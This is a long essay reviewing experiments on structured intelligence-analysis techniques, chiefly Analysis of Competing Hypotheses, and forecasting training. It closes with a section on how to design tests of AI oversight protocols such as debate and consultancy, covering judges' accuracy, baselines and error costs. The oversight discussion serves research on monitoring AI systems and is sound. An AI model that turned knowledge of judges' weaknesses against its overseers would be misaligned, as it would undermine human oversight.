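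The participants in the experiment used ACH badly, but an agency that requires ACH would also be relying on analysts with a half-day of training and their own ideas about evidence. The experiment measured the effect of training people and telling them to use the technique, which is the policy an agency would be adopting. It can't show how well analysts would do if they followed all eight steps exactly. They might do worse, given how the scoring rule treats supporting evidence.

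The notes also provide evidence on whether ACH leaves a useful audit trail. Nine of the 25 people who used it reached a final conclusion that did not match the ratings in their own revised table. In those cases, the table would have misled anyone who later consulted it to find out why the analyst had chosen a particular tribe. Only one person in the ACH group applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency the researchers could judge.

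### Experiments on confirmation bias

Most of the other early experiments tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. The Mitre Corporation's experiment used a more realistic task than the one with the tribes. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 of the company's employees to explain the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. Twelve had experience in intelligence analysis, with a median of nine and a half years. The three possible explanations were that a crewman had rammed the powder into the gun too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that somebody had planted a device. The participants received 60 items of evidence by email in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations.

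Cheikes and colleagues ordered the evidence so that it would mislead participants at first. The first two rounds favoured ramming and the planted device, and contained nothing against any of the explanations. By the end, friction had the least evidence against it, according to the experimenters' own ratings. Half of the participants filled in an ACH table as they read and the other half only afterwards, so that the experimenters could compare how the two groups had rated the evidence.

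Participants gave more weight to new items that supported what they already believed. They still recognised contrary items as contrary, which suggests a milder fault than the blindness to unwelcome facts that critics blamed for the failure over Iraqi weapons. ACH helped only the participants without professional experience, partly because the experienced analysts had shown less bias from the start. This may mean that ACH is good for beginners, or a couple of unusual participants could have produced the pattern, since dividing 24 people by both experience and method leaves about six in each group. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

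Other early studies had similar weaknesses. In one, nine groups of three students all used a collaborative version of ACH, so the study had no comparison group. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. In another, 27 junior engineers used ACH or one of two other techniques, and the ACH users did not consistently do better. Dhami and colleagues point out that the alternatives in that study weren't designed for testing hypotheses, and that some participants in the comparison groups may have known ACH and used it anyway.

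In an experiment Martha Whitesmith published in 2019, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which people give evidence more or less weight because of where it comes in a sequence. According to a reader's notes on the web annotation service Hypothesis (2024), the sample was seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students of King's College London. Whitesmith defends its size by listing well-known studies of the same biases that had fewer than 50 participants, and says it doesn't follow that those studies lacked statistical power. She is right that it doesn't follow, since a small sample can reveal a large effect, but a small sample that shows no effect is weak evidence that there isn't one, and the other studies on her list may have had the same problem.

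In 2021, the psychologist Enide Maegherman and colleagues published a larger test in a legal setting. They gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect appeared guilty. Some had training in ACH, while the control group received only information about cognitive bias. All could then choose further questions to investigate. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and both rated the exonerating evidence as more important. Their estimates of his guilt fell by similar amounts.

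These students showed little sign of the bias that ACH is supposed to cure, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. The control group had also been warned about bias, and that alone might have been enough to prevent it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ACH fails with people who are biased. It does suggest that the technique is hard to use, because only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used its table. On average they rated the table's helpfulness at 57 out of 100. Maegherman (2023), in *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*, acknowledges that participants did not seem to follow the steps despite explicit instructions, but still considers the technique's essential elements promising enough to adapt for courts.

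Simpler aids have worked better in similar experiments. Maegherman describes one by Barbara O'Brien in which people read part of a police file. Those who had to name a prime suspect then reasoned about the rest with more bias. Asking them to think of reasons the suspect might be innocent removed the effect, but asking them to imagine other culprits did not. In a later experiment by Eric Rassin, people who worked through a pen-and-paper tool showed less confirmation bias than people who had only read an alternative account of the crime. Considering a rival hypothesis seems to help only if people also examine what is wrong with the one they favour. Both experiments measured bias, though, and less biased readers won't necessarily reach the right verdict more often.

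### Vaguer evidence and more participants

Mandel and his collaborators designed another experiment to address the complaint about artificial tasks. For *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel. The participants played analysts at a law enforcement agency and judged, in six cases, whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence resembled what real analysts receive. Participants might read in a background check that it was "likely" the suspect belonged to a gang, and informants' claims carried the letter and number codes that intelligence services use to grade a source's reliability and the information's credibility.

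The evidence was too vague for there to be a correct probability to score against, so Karvetski and Mandel measured coherence, meaning whether a person's judgments fit together. Before the cases began, participants said what probability they attached to words such as "likely" and to each code. The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to work out what each person ought to conclude from her own reading of the evidence. They also checked whether people chose the hypothesis they had called more probable, whether the probabilities of the two hypotheses added up to 1, and whether people gave the same answer to pairs of cases that differed only in surface details. Software calculated the inconsistency scores for the ACH group, so addition errors can't explain the result.

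The ACH group had no advantage on any of these tests. Both groups gave probabilities that totalled more than 1, answered matching cases differently, and changed their minds less than their own reading of the evidence required. The ACH users also tended to treat uninformative evidence as informative. For example, if a suspect must be either a gang member or a street artist, a report of a 50% chance that the suspect belongs to a gang favours neither hypothesis, but people filling in the table tended to rate it as more consistent with the hypothesis it mentioned.

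This is stronger evidence than most earlier experiments provide, because the sample was much larger and the evidence more natural. But the participants were members of the public, and coherence is only an indirect sign of accuracy. People with coherent beliefs tend to be more accurate forecasters, but someone's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still all be wrong.

In a related experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin had people judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH, and did have correct answers to score them against. According to the notes on Hypothesis, the sample was 147 Canadians. ACH users' judgments became less coherent and were no more accurate than the control group's. ACH users also treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, in effect counting the same fact twice, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst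 with two reports from the same informant faces the same problem, as does a judge who reads two AI critiques written by copies of the same model.

### Adding the experiments up

In 2024 Mandel and a co-author reviewed the published tests of ACH and found seven articles describing six experiments. They concluded that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may make it worse, although some of its parts might be useful. They advised agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory.

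Two features of this literature should affect confidence in that conclusion. Mandel wrote or co-wrote four of the seven articles, which cover three of the six experiments, so the review was partly an assessment of his own work. This is less worrying because the experiments by the Mitre team, Whitesmith, and Maegherman and colleagues also had largely disappointing results. A bigger problem is that, by the count on Hypothesis, the six experiments included only 69 people who had worked in intelligence: 12 at Mitre, 50 in the British experiment and seven in Whitesmith's. Agencies have trained far more people than that in the technique.

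The reader who posted those notes suggests a more favourable interpretation. Heuer's book has been required reading for so long that everyone in the profession may already know his warnings about confirmation bias, so a control group of analysts would have already received part of the treatment. Most of the untrained British analysts drew tables without being told to, which gives this interpretation some support. If it is right, Heuer's ideas have done some good, but that would be a poor reason to keep teaching the full procedure to people who gain nothing more from it.

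No experiment has properly tested ACH the way agencies often say they want to use it, with a group of experienced analysts working through a large and confusing body of evidence over days or weeks. The existing evidence is good enough to reject the claim that ACH reliably makes an individual analyst much more accurate, but not to show whether it helps some groups on some problems.

### Why other reviews are more favourable

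Stephen Coulthart's favourable rating of ACH contrasts with these results, partly because some of the experiments came too late for him to include. His doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But he also drew on research about the elements of a technique, and those findings were less favourable to ACH than his overall rating. Weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment he ran with 21 graduate students suggested the same. Many other methods also ask analysts to weigh evidence, whereas ACH is distinguished by its rule of counting only the evidence that conflicts with a hypothesis.

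A psychologist's review of three prominent techniques, published in 2023, agreed with Coulthart about brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found no empirical support for ACH. A fair test of brainstorming compares a group with the same number of people who work separately and then pool their ideas, with duplicates removed. In experiments published in 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people working separately produced more ideas, largely because members of a group have to wait for each other to finish speaking. Coulthart likewise concluded that meeting face to face reduces creativity. Groups can recover some of the loss by writing their ideas down or typing them anonymously before they talk. An agency could therefore cite research in favour of "brainstorming" while running the kind of meeting that did worse in these experiments. A longer list of ideas is also useful only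 if it includes the right one and somebody picks it out.

Support for devil's advocacy comes largely from research on organisations, including experiments on predictions and group decisions. These findings conflict with the research cited in the RAND pilot, where an appointed critic sometimes left people more confident in their original view. Both could be right, because a group may take a critic seriously when she has information the others lack but dismiss her when everyone knows she is playing a part. An agency that appoints a devil's advocate can't tell in advance which will happen, and the existing experiments were not designed to answer this for intelligence analysts.

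The most encouraging recent result is for TRACE, a web application that supports an analyst's reasoning without imposing a fixed order of steps. Researchers funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm built it and compared it with unaided work and with a more typical technique that made users follow a set sequence. The participants, American graduates recruited online, wrote up their conclusions on fictional intelligence problems. Those who used TRACE produced better reasoning than either other group.

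The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. But they had designed TRACE themselves, and they scored the quality of written reasoning. Heuer told the National Research Council in 2009 that quality of analysis was a better test of his techniques than accuracy, but a well-argued report can still reach the wrong conclusion. The sequential technique also differed from ACH, because it had no table and allowed users to count supporting evidence, so TRACE's better result doesn't directly show that it outperforms Heuer's method.

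Other researchers tested the table alone, giving 161 people at a British university, nearly all students, the same evidence in one of three layouts: Heuer's table, with hypotheses in columns; the same table turned on its side, with hypotheses in rows; or plain paragraphs. Most of those who saw Heuer's layout or the paragraphs chose the hypothesis that looks best when only supporting evidence is counted. Most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows chose the other hypothesis. This was a single experiment, and its problems had only two hypotheses, but it raises some doubt about ACH because turning the table on its side seemed to reduce the bias the table was supposed to prevent.

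The same researchers then tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets with no ACH training to see how common the bias was. About 19% chose as if they counted only supporting evidence, and 15% as if they counted only conflicting evidence, which is the rule in ACH. The other 66% chose as if they balanced the two, which is a better rule than the one the training would have taught them. Nearly all of those who balanced the evidence changed their answer when the credibility of the sources changed. Only a third of those who relied on conflicting evidence did so, though that group had just nine people.

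## Why a sensible procedure can fail to improve accuracy, and what did improve it

Heuer designed ACH to correct real faults in human reasoning, but most experiments found that it improved accuracy little or not at all. Critics have proposed several explanations, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### Warnings that push in only one direction

Many structured techniques encourage analysts to doubt themselves. In 2018 Welton Chang, Mandel, Tetlock and a colleague objected that agencies treat each bias as an error in only one direction. But people can also have too little confidence, so a warning against overconfidence will harm the judgment of those who are already too cautious.

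Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 events a 75% chance, and 90 of them happen. Her Brier score is 0.11. After a course on overconfidence, she gives the same events 65%, and her score worsens to 0.15. If she had raised her forecasts to 90%, she would have scored 0.09. A colleague gives each of 100 other events a 90% chance, but only 75 happen, and he scores 0.21. When he takes the same course and lowers his forecasts to 80%, his score improves to 0.19. The trainer can't know whether the course will help without knowing whether the analysts were overconfident to begin with.

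Canadian analysts resembled the first analyst. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could convert the wording of 2,013 of them into probabilities. These forecasts were very well calibrated overall, but underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 1,514 forecasts to which 15 analysts had assigned numerical probabilities for internal use. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They were also underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

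A general warning against overconfidence would probably have made these forecasts less useful, but nobody has run that experiment. The studies also don't show that training made the analysts cautious. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers. They also think that overconfidence usually harms an intelligence service more than underconfidence does, so an agency that knows nothing about its analysts' calibration could reasonably warn them. That reason is much weaker if the agency could check their calibration. The same problem can arise with AI oversight, for example if a critic that finds too many faults advises a judge who already rejects too many good answers.

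### Random error in the ratings

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on such estimates, later asked his colleagues what probability they took this to mean. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) requires dozens of judgments about whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis. That word is vague enough that two analysts can follow the instructions and rate the same evidence differently. Suppose a country holds military exercises near its border every spring. One analyst rates this spring's exercises as highly consistent with an attack, because a country planning an attack would almost certainly still hold them. Another gives them a zero, because they make an attack hardly any more likely.

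Small errors of this kind can change the result. Say an analyst rates 12 items of evidence against each of two hypotheses and adds up the ratings, and that hypothesis A would lead B by two points if every rating were right. Each actual rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two in three fall within half a point of the right value. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the error in the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

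$$\sigma = 0.5 \times \sqrt{12 + 12} \approx 2.45$$

and the chance that B comes out ahead is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-2}{2.45}\right) \approx 0.21$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The table therefore favours the wrong hypothesis about 21% of the time, although few of the ratings are far off.

Splitting a judgment into more parts can help or hurt, depending on how much information each part adds. If the analyst rates 48 items instead of 12, and the new ones favour A as much as the old ones did, A's true lead grows from two points to eight while the standard deviation only doubles, to 4.9. The chance of a reversal falls to 5%. But if the 36 new items have no bearing on the question, the lead stays at two points and the chance of a reversal rises to 34%.

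Whether the table helps also depends on how well the analyst would have done without it. The 12 ratings are more accurate than her overall impression of A's lead if that impression has a random error of more than 2.45 points, and less accurate if the error is smaller. Nobody seems to have measured both the error in the ratings and the error in the overall impression for analysts who use ACH. The calculation may also overstate the technique's accuracy, because one misunderstanding can affect a hypothesis's whole column of ratings. If the errors within each column have a correlation of just 0.2, the chance of a reversal rises from 21% to 32%.

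Splitting a question can also introduce a systematic error. In the British experiment, two of the four tribes were hostile and two were friendly. The analysts' probabilities that the captured man was hostile and that he was friendly added up to about 1, as they should, but their probabilities for the four separate tribes added up to far more than 1. Mandel had found a similar effect in 2005 among students, whose estimates for terrorism by Al Qaeda and for terrorism by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism as a whole. A checklist that asks a judge about six possible faults might similarly inflate her sense that something is wrong, though neither study tested that.

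### Gains that never reach the verdict

ACH made the British analysts far better at recognising which evidence was useful, but their verdicts were no more accurate. An analysis of their errors suggests why. Some of the error arose because the analysts' probabilities were too high overall, and the rest because they divided them wrongly among the tribes. The first kind made up 73% of the error in the ACH group and 50% in the control group. ACH helped the analysts read the evidence, but much of the error came later, when they turned their impressions into numbers, and none of the eight steps covers that.

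This comes from one experiment on one problem, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere, but it is a good reason to find out where people go wrong before designing a procedure to help them. The office manager with the disputed contract might receive a perfect critique showing that the AI system's answer omits when a posted acceptance takes effect. She would then know about the gap, but if her real difficulty is judging whether it matters, her verdict may not change.

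### Lost thinking and unearned confidence

A procedure also takes time and attention that people might have used better. The British experiment provides some evidence of this, since the analysts using ACH were much less likely than the others to take account of the tribes' shares of the population. The evidence is indirect because it comes from what the analysts wrote down, and some of those using ACH may have considered the shares but had no obvious place in the table to put them. But their probabilities were no better than the other group's, so if they did consider the shares, it doesn't seem to have helped much.

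The idea that structured techniques create unearned confidence is plausible but still mostly conjecture. A completed ACH table looks objective even though every cell contains somebody's opinion, so the analyst and her readers may trust the conclusion more than they should. But the researchers who tested ACH mostly measured bias, coherence and accuracy, and did not check whether filling in the table made people more confident without making them more accurate. The nearest evidence is the research on devil's advocacy, in which an appointed critic sometimes left people more confident in their original view.

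This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask people who did and didn't use the technique how likely their verdict is to be right, then compare their answers with the share of verdicts that prove right. They could also show readers the same conclusion with and without a table attached. It would be harder to test whether an agency's managers, having paid for training, stop looking for other ways to reduce error. Critics of the techniques have suggested that this happens too, but nobody has measured it.

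### Correcting the answers afterwards

Structured techniques are meant to change how people think. An alternative is to let people think as they like and then correct the numbers they produce. The researchers in the British experiment tried this with the same 50 analysts, and it worked much better than ACH.

They began by making each analyst's probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of {.2, .3, .4, .3}, which total 1.2. The researchers looked for the set of figures that adds up to 1 and is as close as possible to hers, measured by the sum of the squared differences. As long as no figure falls below zero, the solution is to take the same amount off each one:

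$$c_i = p_i - \frac{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\right) - 1}{k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the analyst's probability for tribe $i$, $c_i$ is the corrected probability, and $k$ is the number of tribes. The excess is 0.2, so each figure drops by 0.05 and the result is {.15, .25, .35, .25}. Across the 50 analysts, this correction reduced the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15 (35%). Simply dividing each figure by the total would have reduced it slightly more, to 0.13.

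The researchers then averaged the corrected figures. Averaging across all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below where it started. Averaging as few as three people provided most of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help, although it had in an earlier study with general-knowledge questions.

The researchers caution that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Random probabilities that add up to 1 average about 25% for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer to this problem. Correcting and averaging enough random answers therefore cuts their error from 0.33 to about 0.14, or by nearly 60%, although they contain no information about the problem. Even the average of all 50 analysts was barely more accurate than using the tribes' shares of the population.

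However, averaging did extract some knowledge. As the groups got larger, the analysts' average ranking of the tribes got closer to the correct order, while the average of random answers did not. Averaging also takes little extra effort if several people are already looking at the question. But it can't remove an error that everyone shares, which is a serious limitation if the judges have all read the same persuasive AI-written argument.

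Another kind of correction deals with underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes took the Canadian forecasts and made them more extreme with the formula

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

where $f$ is the original forecast and $t$ the new one. Any $a$ above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%. The best value for these forecasts was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. Since the analysts used a scale with only nine points, the researchers rounded each result to the nearest one, so that 75% became 90%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

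They chose the value of $a$ that worked best on the same forecasts they then scored, so the correction would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. It also turned 90% into 100%, which a policymaker might reasonably object to. They advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts, because it would do harm if those agencies' analysts were overconfident. Like a warning against overconfidence, the correction shifts confidence in one direction, and someone has to find out whether that direction is right.

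The evidence for prediction markets inside intelligence agencies is weaker than it looks. A 2018 study reported that a classified American market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Most reports don't give numerical probabilities, so five analysts estimated the probability each one implied, after making their own forecasts on the same questions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalyzes the data and shows that the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188 respectively (lower is better). The probabilities they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252, but also tended to follow the analysts' own opinions. The reports may therefore have been less accurate than the market, or the analysts may have misinterpreted them.

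### Training that raised accuracy

The best evidence that a short course can improve judgment comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran between 2011 and 2015. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute its success to training, teams and prediction markets, putting the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining forecasts. Of these, training is the most similar to the structured techniques the agencies had been using.

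The project randomly assigned volunteers to different training conditions and scored their forecasts of real events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. They could update a forecast until the question closed. In the first year, some participants received no training, while others took a course of about 45 minutes in either probability or scenarios.

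The probability course taught people to begin with a comparison class, a group of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome had occurred. It also advised them to average independent estimates, use statistical models where these existed, and watch for common biases. One question in 2011 was whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, because that was how often such clashes had occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, which illustrates why a single case is weak evidence of whether a method works.

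The scenario course asked people to imagine best and worst cases, question their assumptions and make sure their probabilities added up. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers all four years of the tournament, describes the course as very similar to training that intelligence agencies already used. The project merged the two courses in the second year. The table gives the results for people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year.

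| Year and training | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Brier score, trained | Brier score, untrained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 119 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 113 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 205 | 194 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 3, combined | 97 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 6% |
| 4, combined | 102 | 131 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% |

These scores use the doubled version of the Brier score, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50. The gains are modest but worthwhile for less than an hour of training, and they appeared in all four years.

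The table leaves out people who answered few questions. Trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year, so this filter may have biased the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. However, Mellers and colleagues did not apply the filter and also found that both courses improved accuracy. In their larger sample, which included people working in teams, probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training.

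The success of the scenario course shows that structured techniques can work. Training in a method much like the one the agencies were teaching made people more accurate, at least when it included advice about making probabilities add up, which ACH lacks.

Nobody knows which parts of the training improved accuracy. In the fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used, and those who cited comparison classes were more accurate. But they chose when to cite them, and may have chosen questions where good historical data made forecasting easier. Forecasts marked as using a review of past mistakes were much less accurate, probably because forecasters did these reviews after they had already made mistakes.

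Working in teams helped even more than training. In the first year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open, untrained people scored 0.40 alone and 0.33 in teams, and teams with probability training scored 0.30. The project assigned people to teams at random, so the comparison is fair, although the teams also received advice on how to work together. In the second year, teams of the top 2% of forecasters scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary trained teams. The project had picked these forecasters for their skill, so this difference doesn't show how much working together contributed.

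Unlike the Canadian analysts, the tournament's forecasters were overconfident. When they said soon after a question opened that something was certain, they were right only about 70% of the time. Training reduced their overconfidence, so for this group a warning against overconfidence moved forecasts in the right direction.

### Scoring and revision

The Good Judgment Project revised its training course every year. In the third year it added a section on politics and short quizzes. In the fourth, it changed the advice to "select the right questions" into advice about how much effort each question deserved. The gains in accuracy from training were 10% to 12% in the first two years and 6% to 7% in the last two, though the questions and participants also changed. These results don't show that the revisions improved the course. But the project did measure every year whether the course still worked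 and roughly how well, so if it had failed, the organisers would have known within months and could have dropped it.

The other successes also depended on knowing the right answers. Mandel and Barnes could not have found that the Canadian analysts were underconfident without checking what happened after each forecast. Such checks require analysts to write their forecasts carefully. Outside experts could clearly determine the outcome of only about 80% of the numerical forecasts. For the rest, the analyst usually had not defined the event precisely enough.

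Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that structured techniques are valuable even if they improve accuracy only modestly, because they leave a record that others can review as events develop, and because analysts need feedback to get better. He also says that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, but there is much less evidence for that claim. His point about feedback is good, but a record provides feedback only if somebody compares it with what happened. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know which biases their analysts have.

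## Choosing the outcome and the comparison for a test of AI oversight

The Good Judgment Project could tell whether its course worked because it had decided what to score and whom to compare. A test of an AI oversight protocol requires the same two decisions, and they can reverse the conclusion. For example, data from the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues could support either recommending the protocol or rejecting it, depending on those decisions.

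The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer unaided. They then discussed the question with an older OpenAI chatbot, without searching the web, and gave a final probability. This took about seven minutes per question. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right. They had chosen each person's four questions so that the chatbot got exactly three right when asked directly beforehand. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants also read two arguments written by the chatbot, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias.

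Before talking to the chatbot, participants were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the two groups' gains in accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .43). Across both groups, accuracy after the chat was 71%, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every answer from the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time.

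| Outcome | With arguments | Without arguments | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.73 | 0.69 | No clear difference |
| Accuracy compared with the chatbot's 0.75 | Not significantly lower | Significantly lower | Arguments |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | Higher | Lower | Arguments |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 | No arguments |

The direct comparison between people with and without the arguments found no clear difference, but comparing each group with the chatbot could suggest that the arguments helped. An advocate could truthfully write that people without the arguments did worse than the chatbot and that people with them did about as well. A score of 69% can be just far enough from the chatbot's score that chance would not explain the difference, while 73% is just close enough that it would, even when chance could easily explain the gap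 between 69% and 73%.

The result for questions the chatbot got wrong is more interesting (p < .001), because catching errors is the main purpose of oversight. The improvement could also be large, about 16 points if the whole four-point gap in overall accuracy came from this quarter of the questions. But the researchers had not planned this analysis before seeing the data. A related test that they had planned found no evidence that the arguments helped people follow the chatbot more when it was right than when it was wrong. The arguments may have made people less willing to follow it in both cases.

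That reluctance also helps to explain why people who had read the arguments had worse Brier scores. After talking to the chatbot, they multiplied their odds on its answer by about three on average, compared with about five for people who had not read the arguments. The chatbot was usually right, so greater confidence in its answer usually improved a person's score. Recchia and colleagues warn that the difference in Brier scores may not appear where people defer less or the AI system is wrong more often.

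A firm that uses its staff's stated confidence to decide which answers to send to a lawyer should care about the Brier score, and on this evidence it would leave the arguments out. A team worried mostly about rare and serious errors might want to test the arguments again.

### Accuracy depends on how often the system is right

A judge's overall accuracy combines two different abilities, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones:

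$$A = pR + (1-p)W$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions the AI system gets right, $R$ is the judge's accuracy on those questions, and $W$ is her accuracy on the rest. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, so $W$ was 37.5%. The participants' overall accuracy was 71%, so $R$ must have been about 82%.

Even 37.5% overstates how often people caught an error. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations behind that figure. In 20 of them, the chatbot supported the correct answer, although it had chosen the wrong one beforehand. Another 12 participants had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, used an outside source, or apparently gave the opposite answer to the one they intended. The other 40 people, 21% of the 192, got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. A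 trial that reported only overall accuracy would not have separated these cases.

Overall accuracy can also favour different protocols depending on how good the AI system is. Suppose a company is choosing between two protocols, called Gentle and Tough. Under Gentle, judges accept 90% of right answers and reject 20% of wrong ones. Under Tough, they accept 85% of right answers and reject 38% of wrong ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, Tough is slightly more accurate:

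$$\text{Gentle: } 0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.725$$

$$\text{Tough: } 0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.38 = 0.7325$$

If the system improves until it is right 95% of the time, Gentle's accuracy rises to 0.865 and Tough's only to 0.8265. Gentle overtakes Tough when the system is right about 78% of the time. The judges are as good at each task as before, but there are now many more right answers for Tough to reject.

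An experimenter who makes the system wrong half the time, as many have done, would find a bigger advantage for Tough (0.615 against 0.55). Each of these results is valid only for a system with the error rate used. Researchers should report $R$ and $W$ separately so that readers can predict the result for the error rate of the system they use. That prediction is only approximate, because $R$ and $W$ can change too. For example, judges who discover that a system is nearly always right may stop checking it carefully.

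Accepting everything is more accurate than either protocol, scoring 0.75 with the weaker system and 0.95 with the stronger one. Gentle would be more accurate only if the system were right less than 67% of the time, and Tough only if it were right less than 72% of the time. By this standard, almost any checking of a very good system looks like a waste of time.

That conclusion assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is seldom true. If the office manager wrongly accepts that her firm has no contract, it may buy another machine and end up paying for both. If she wrongly rejects a correct answer, she pays a lawyer to confirm it. The average cost of mistakes per answer is

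$$C = p(1-R)\,c_F + (1-p)(1-W)\,c_M$$

where $c_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ is the cost of a missed error. Say that a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The last row of the table counts the cost of one false alarm as 1.

| | Gentle | Tough | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, system right 75% of the time | 0.725 | 0.7325 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, system right 95% of the time | 0.865 | 0.8265 | 0.95 |
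| Average cost of mistakes, system right 95% of the time | 0.495 | 0.4525 | 0.50 |

With the better system, Tough has the lowest accuracy, but its errors also do the least total harm. They do less harm than Gentle's whenever a missed error is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and less than those from accepting everything when the ratio is above 7.5.

The savings are small, though, even before subtracting the cost of the protocol. If a lawyer's confirmation costs $400, Tough saves $19 per answer compared with accepting everything, and Gentle saves $2. An hour of a manager's time spent reading a debate would probably use up either saving. If a missed error cost a hundred times as much as a false alarm, Tough would save $703 per answer, which would justify the hour. People will disagree about this ratio, but they should estimate it before they see which protocol it favours.

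### What to compare the protocol with

The most natural comparison, with the same kind of judge working without help, combines the effect of the protocol with the effect of seeing a good AI system's answers. In Study 1 of *Confirmation bias*, this comparison would make the protocol look like a success, because people improved from 55% to 71% after using the chatbot. To learn what the arguments added, the researchers needed the group that talked to the chatbot without reading the arguments.

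Comparing a protocol with the judge alone is even less informative when the AI systems know something the judge doesn't. In several debate experiments, the debaters could read a story and the judge could not, so almost any exchange that quoted the story would have helped the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. They point out that it also arises in less obvious forms, because there is no agreed way to adjust for how much information or intelligence each protocol gives the judge.

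A test can also compare each judge's verdicts before and after the protocol. Carro and colleagues did this to separate what people learned from a debate from what they already knew. Without the earlier verdict, a good score can be misleading. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 judged correctly 79% of the time after reading a debate, down from 85% beforehand.

The judges' starting accuracy also affects the comparison. In the main debate experiment, the human judges started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from chance on two-answer questions. If they had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, they would have risen to about 50%. Some of their improvement to 57.6% may therefore have come from giving up wrong beliefs rather than recognising better arguments. The judges assigned to consultancy started at 51.25%, so random guessing would not have raised their accuracy, and they finished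 at 48.75%. Debate did about 19 percentage points better than consultancy when measured by change in accuracy, and about nine points better when measured by final accuracy.

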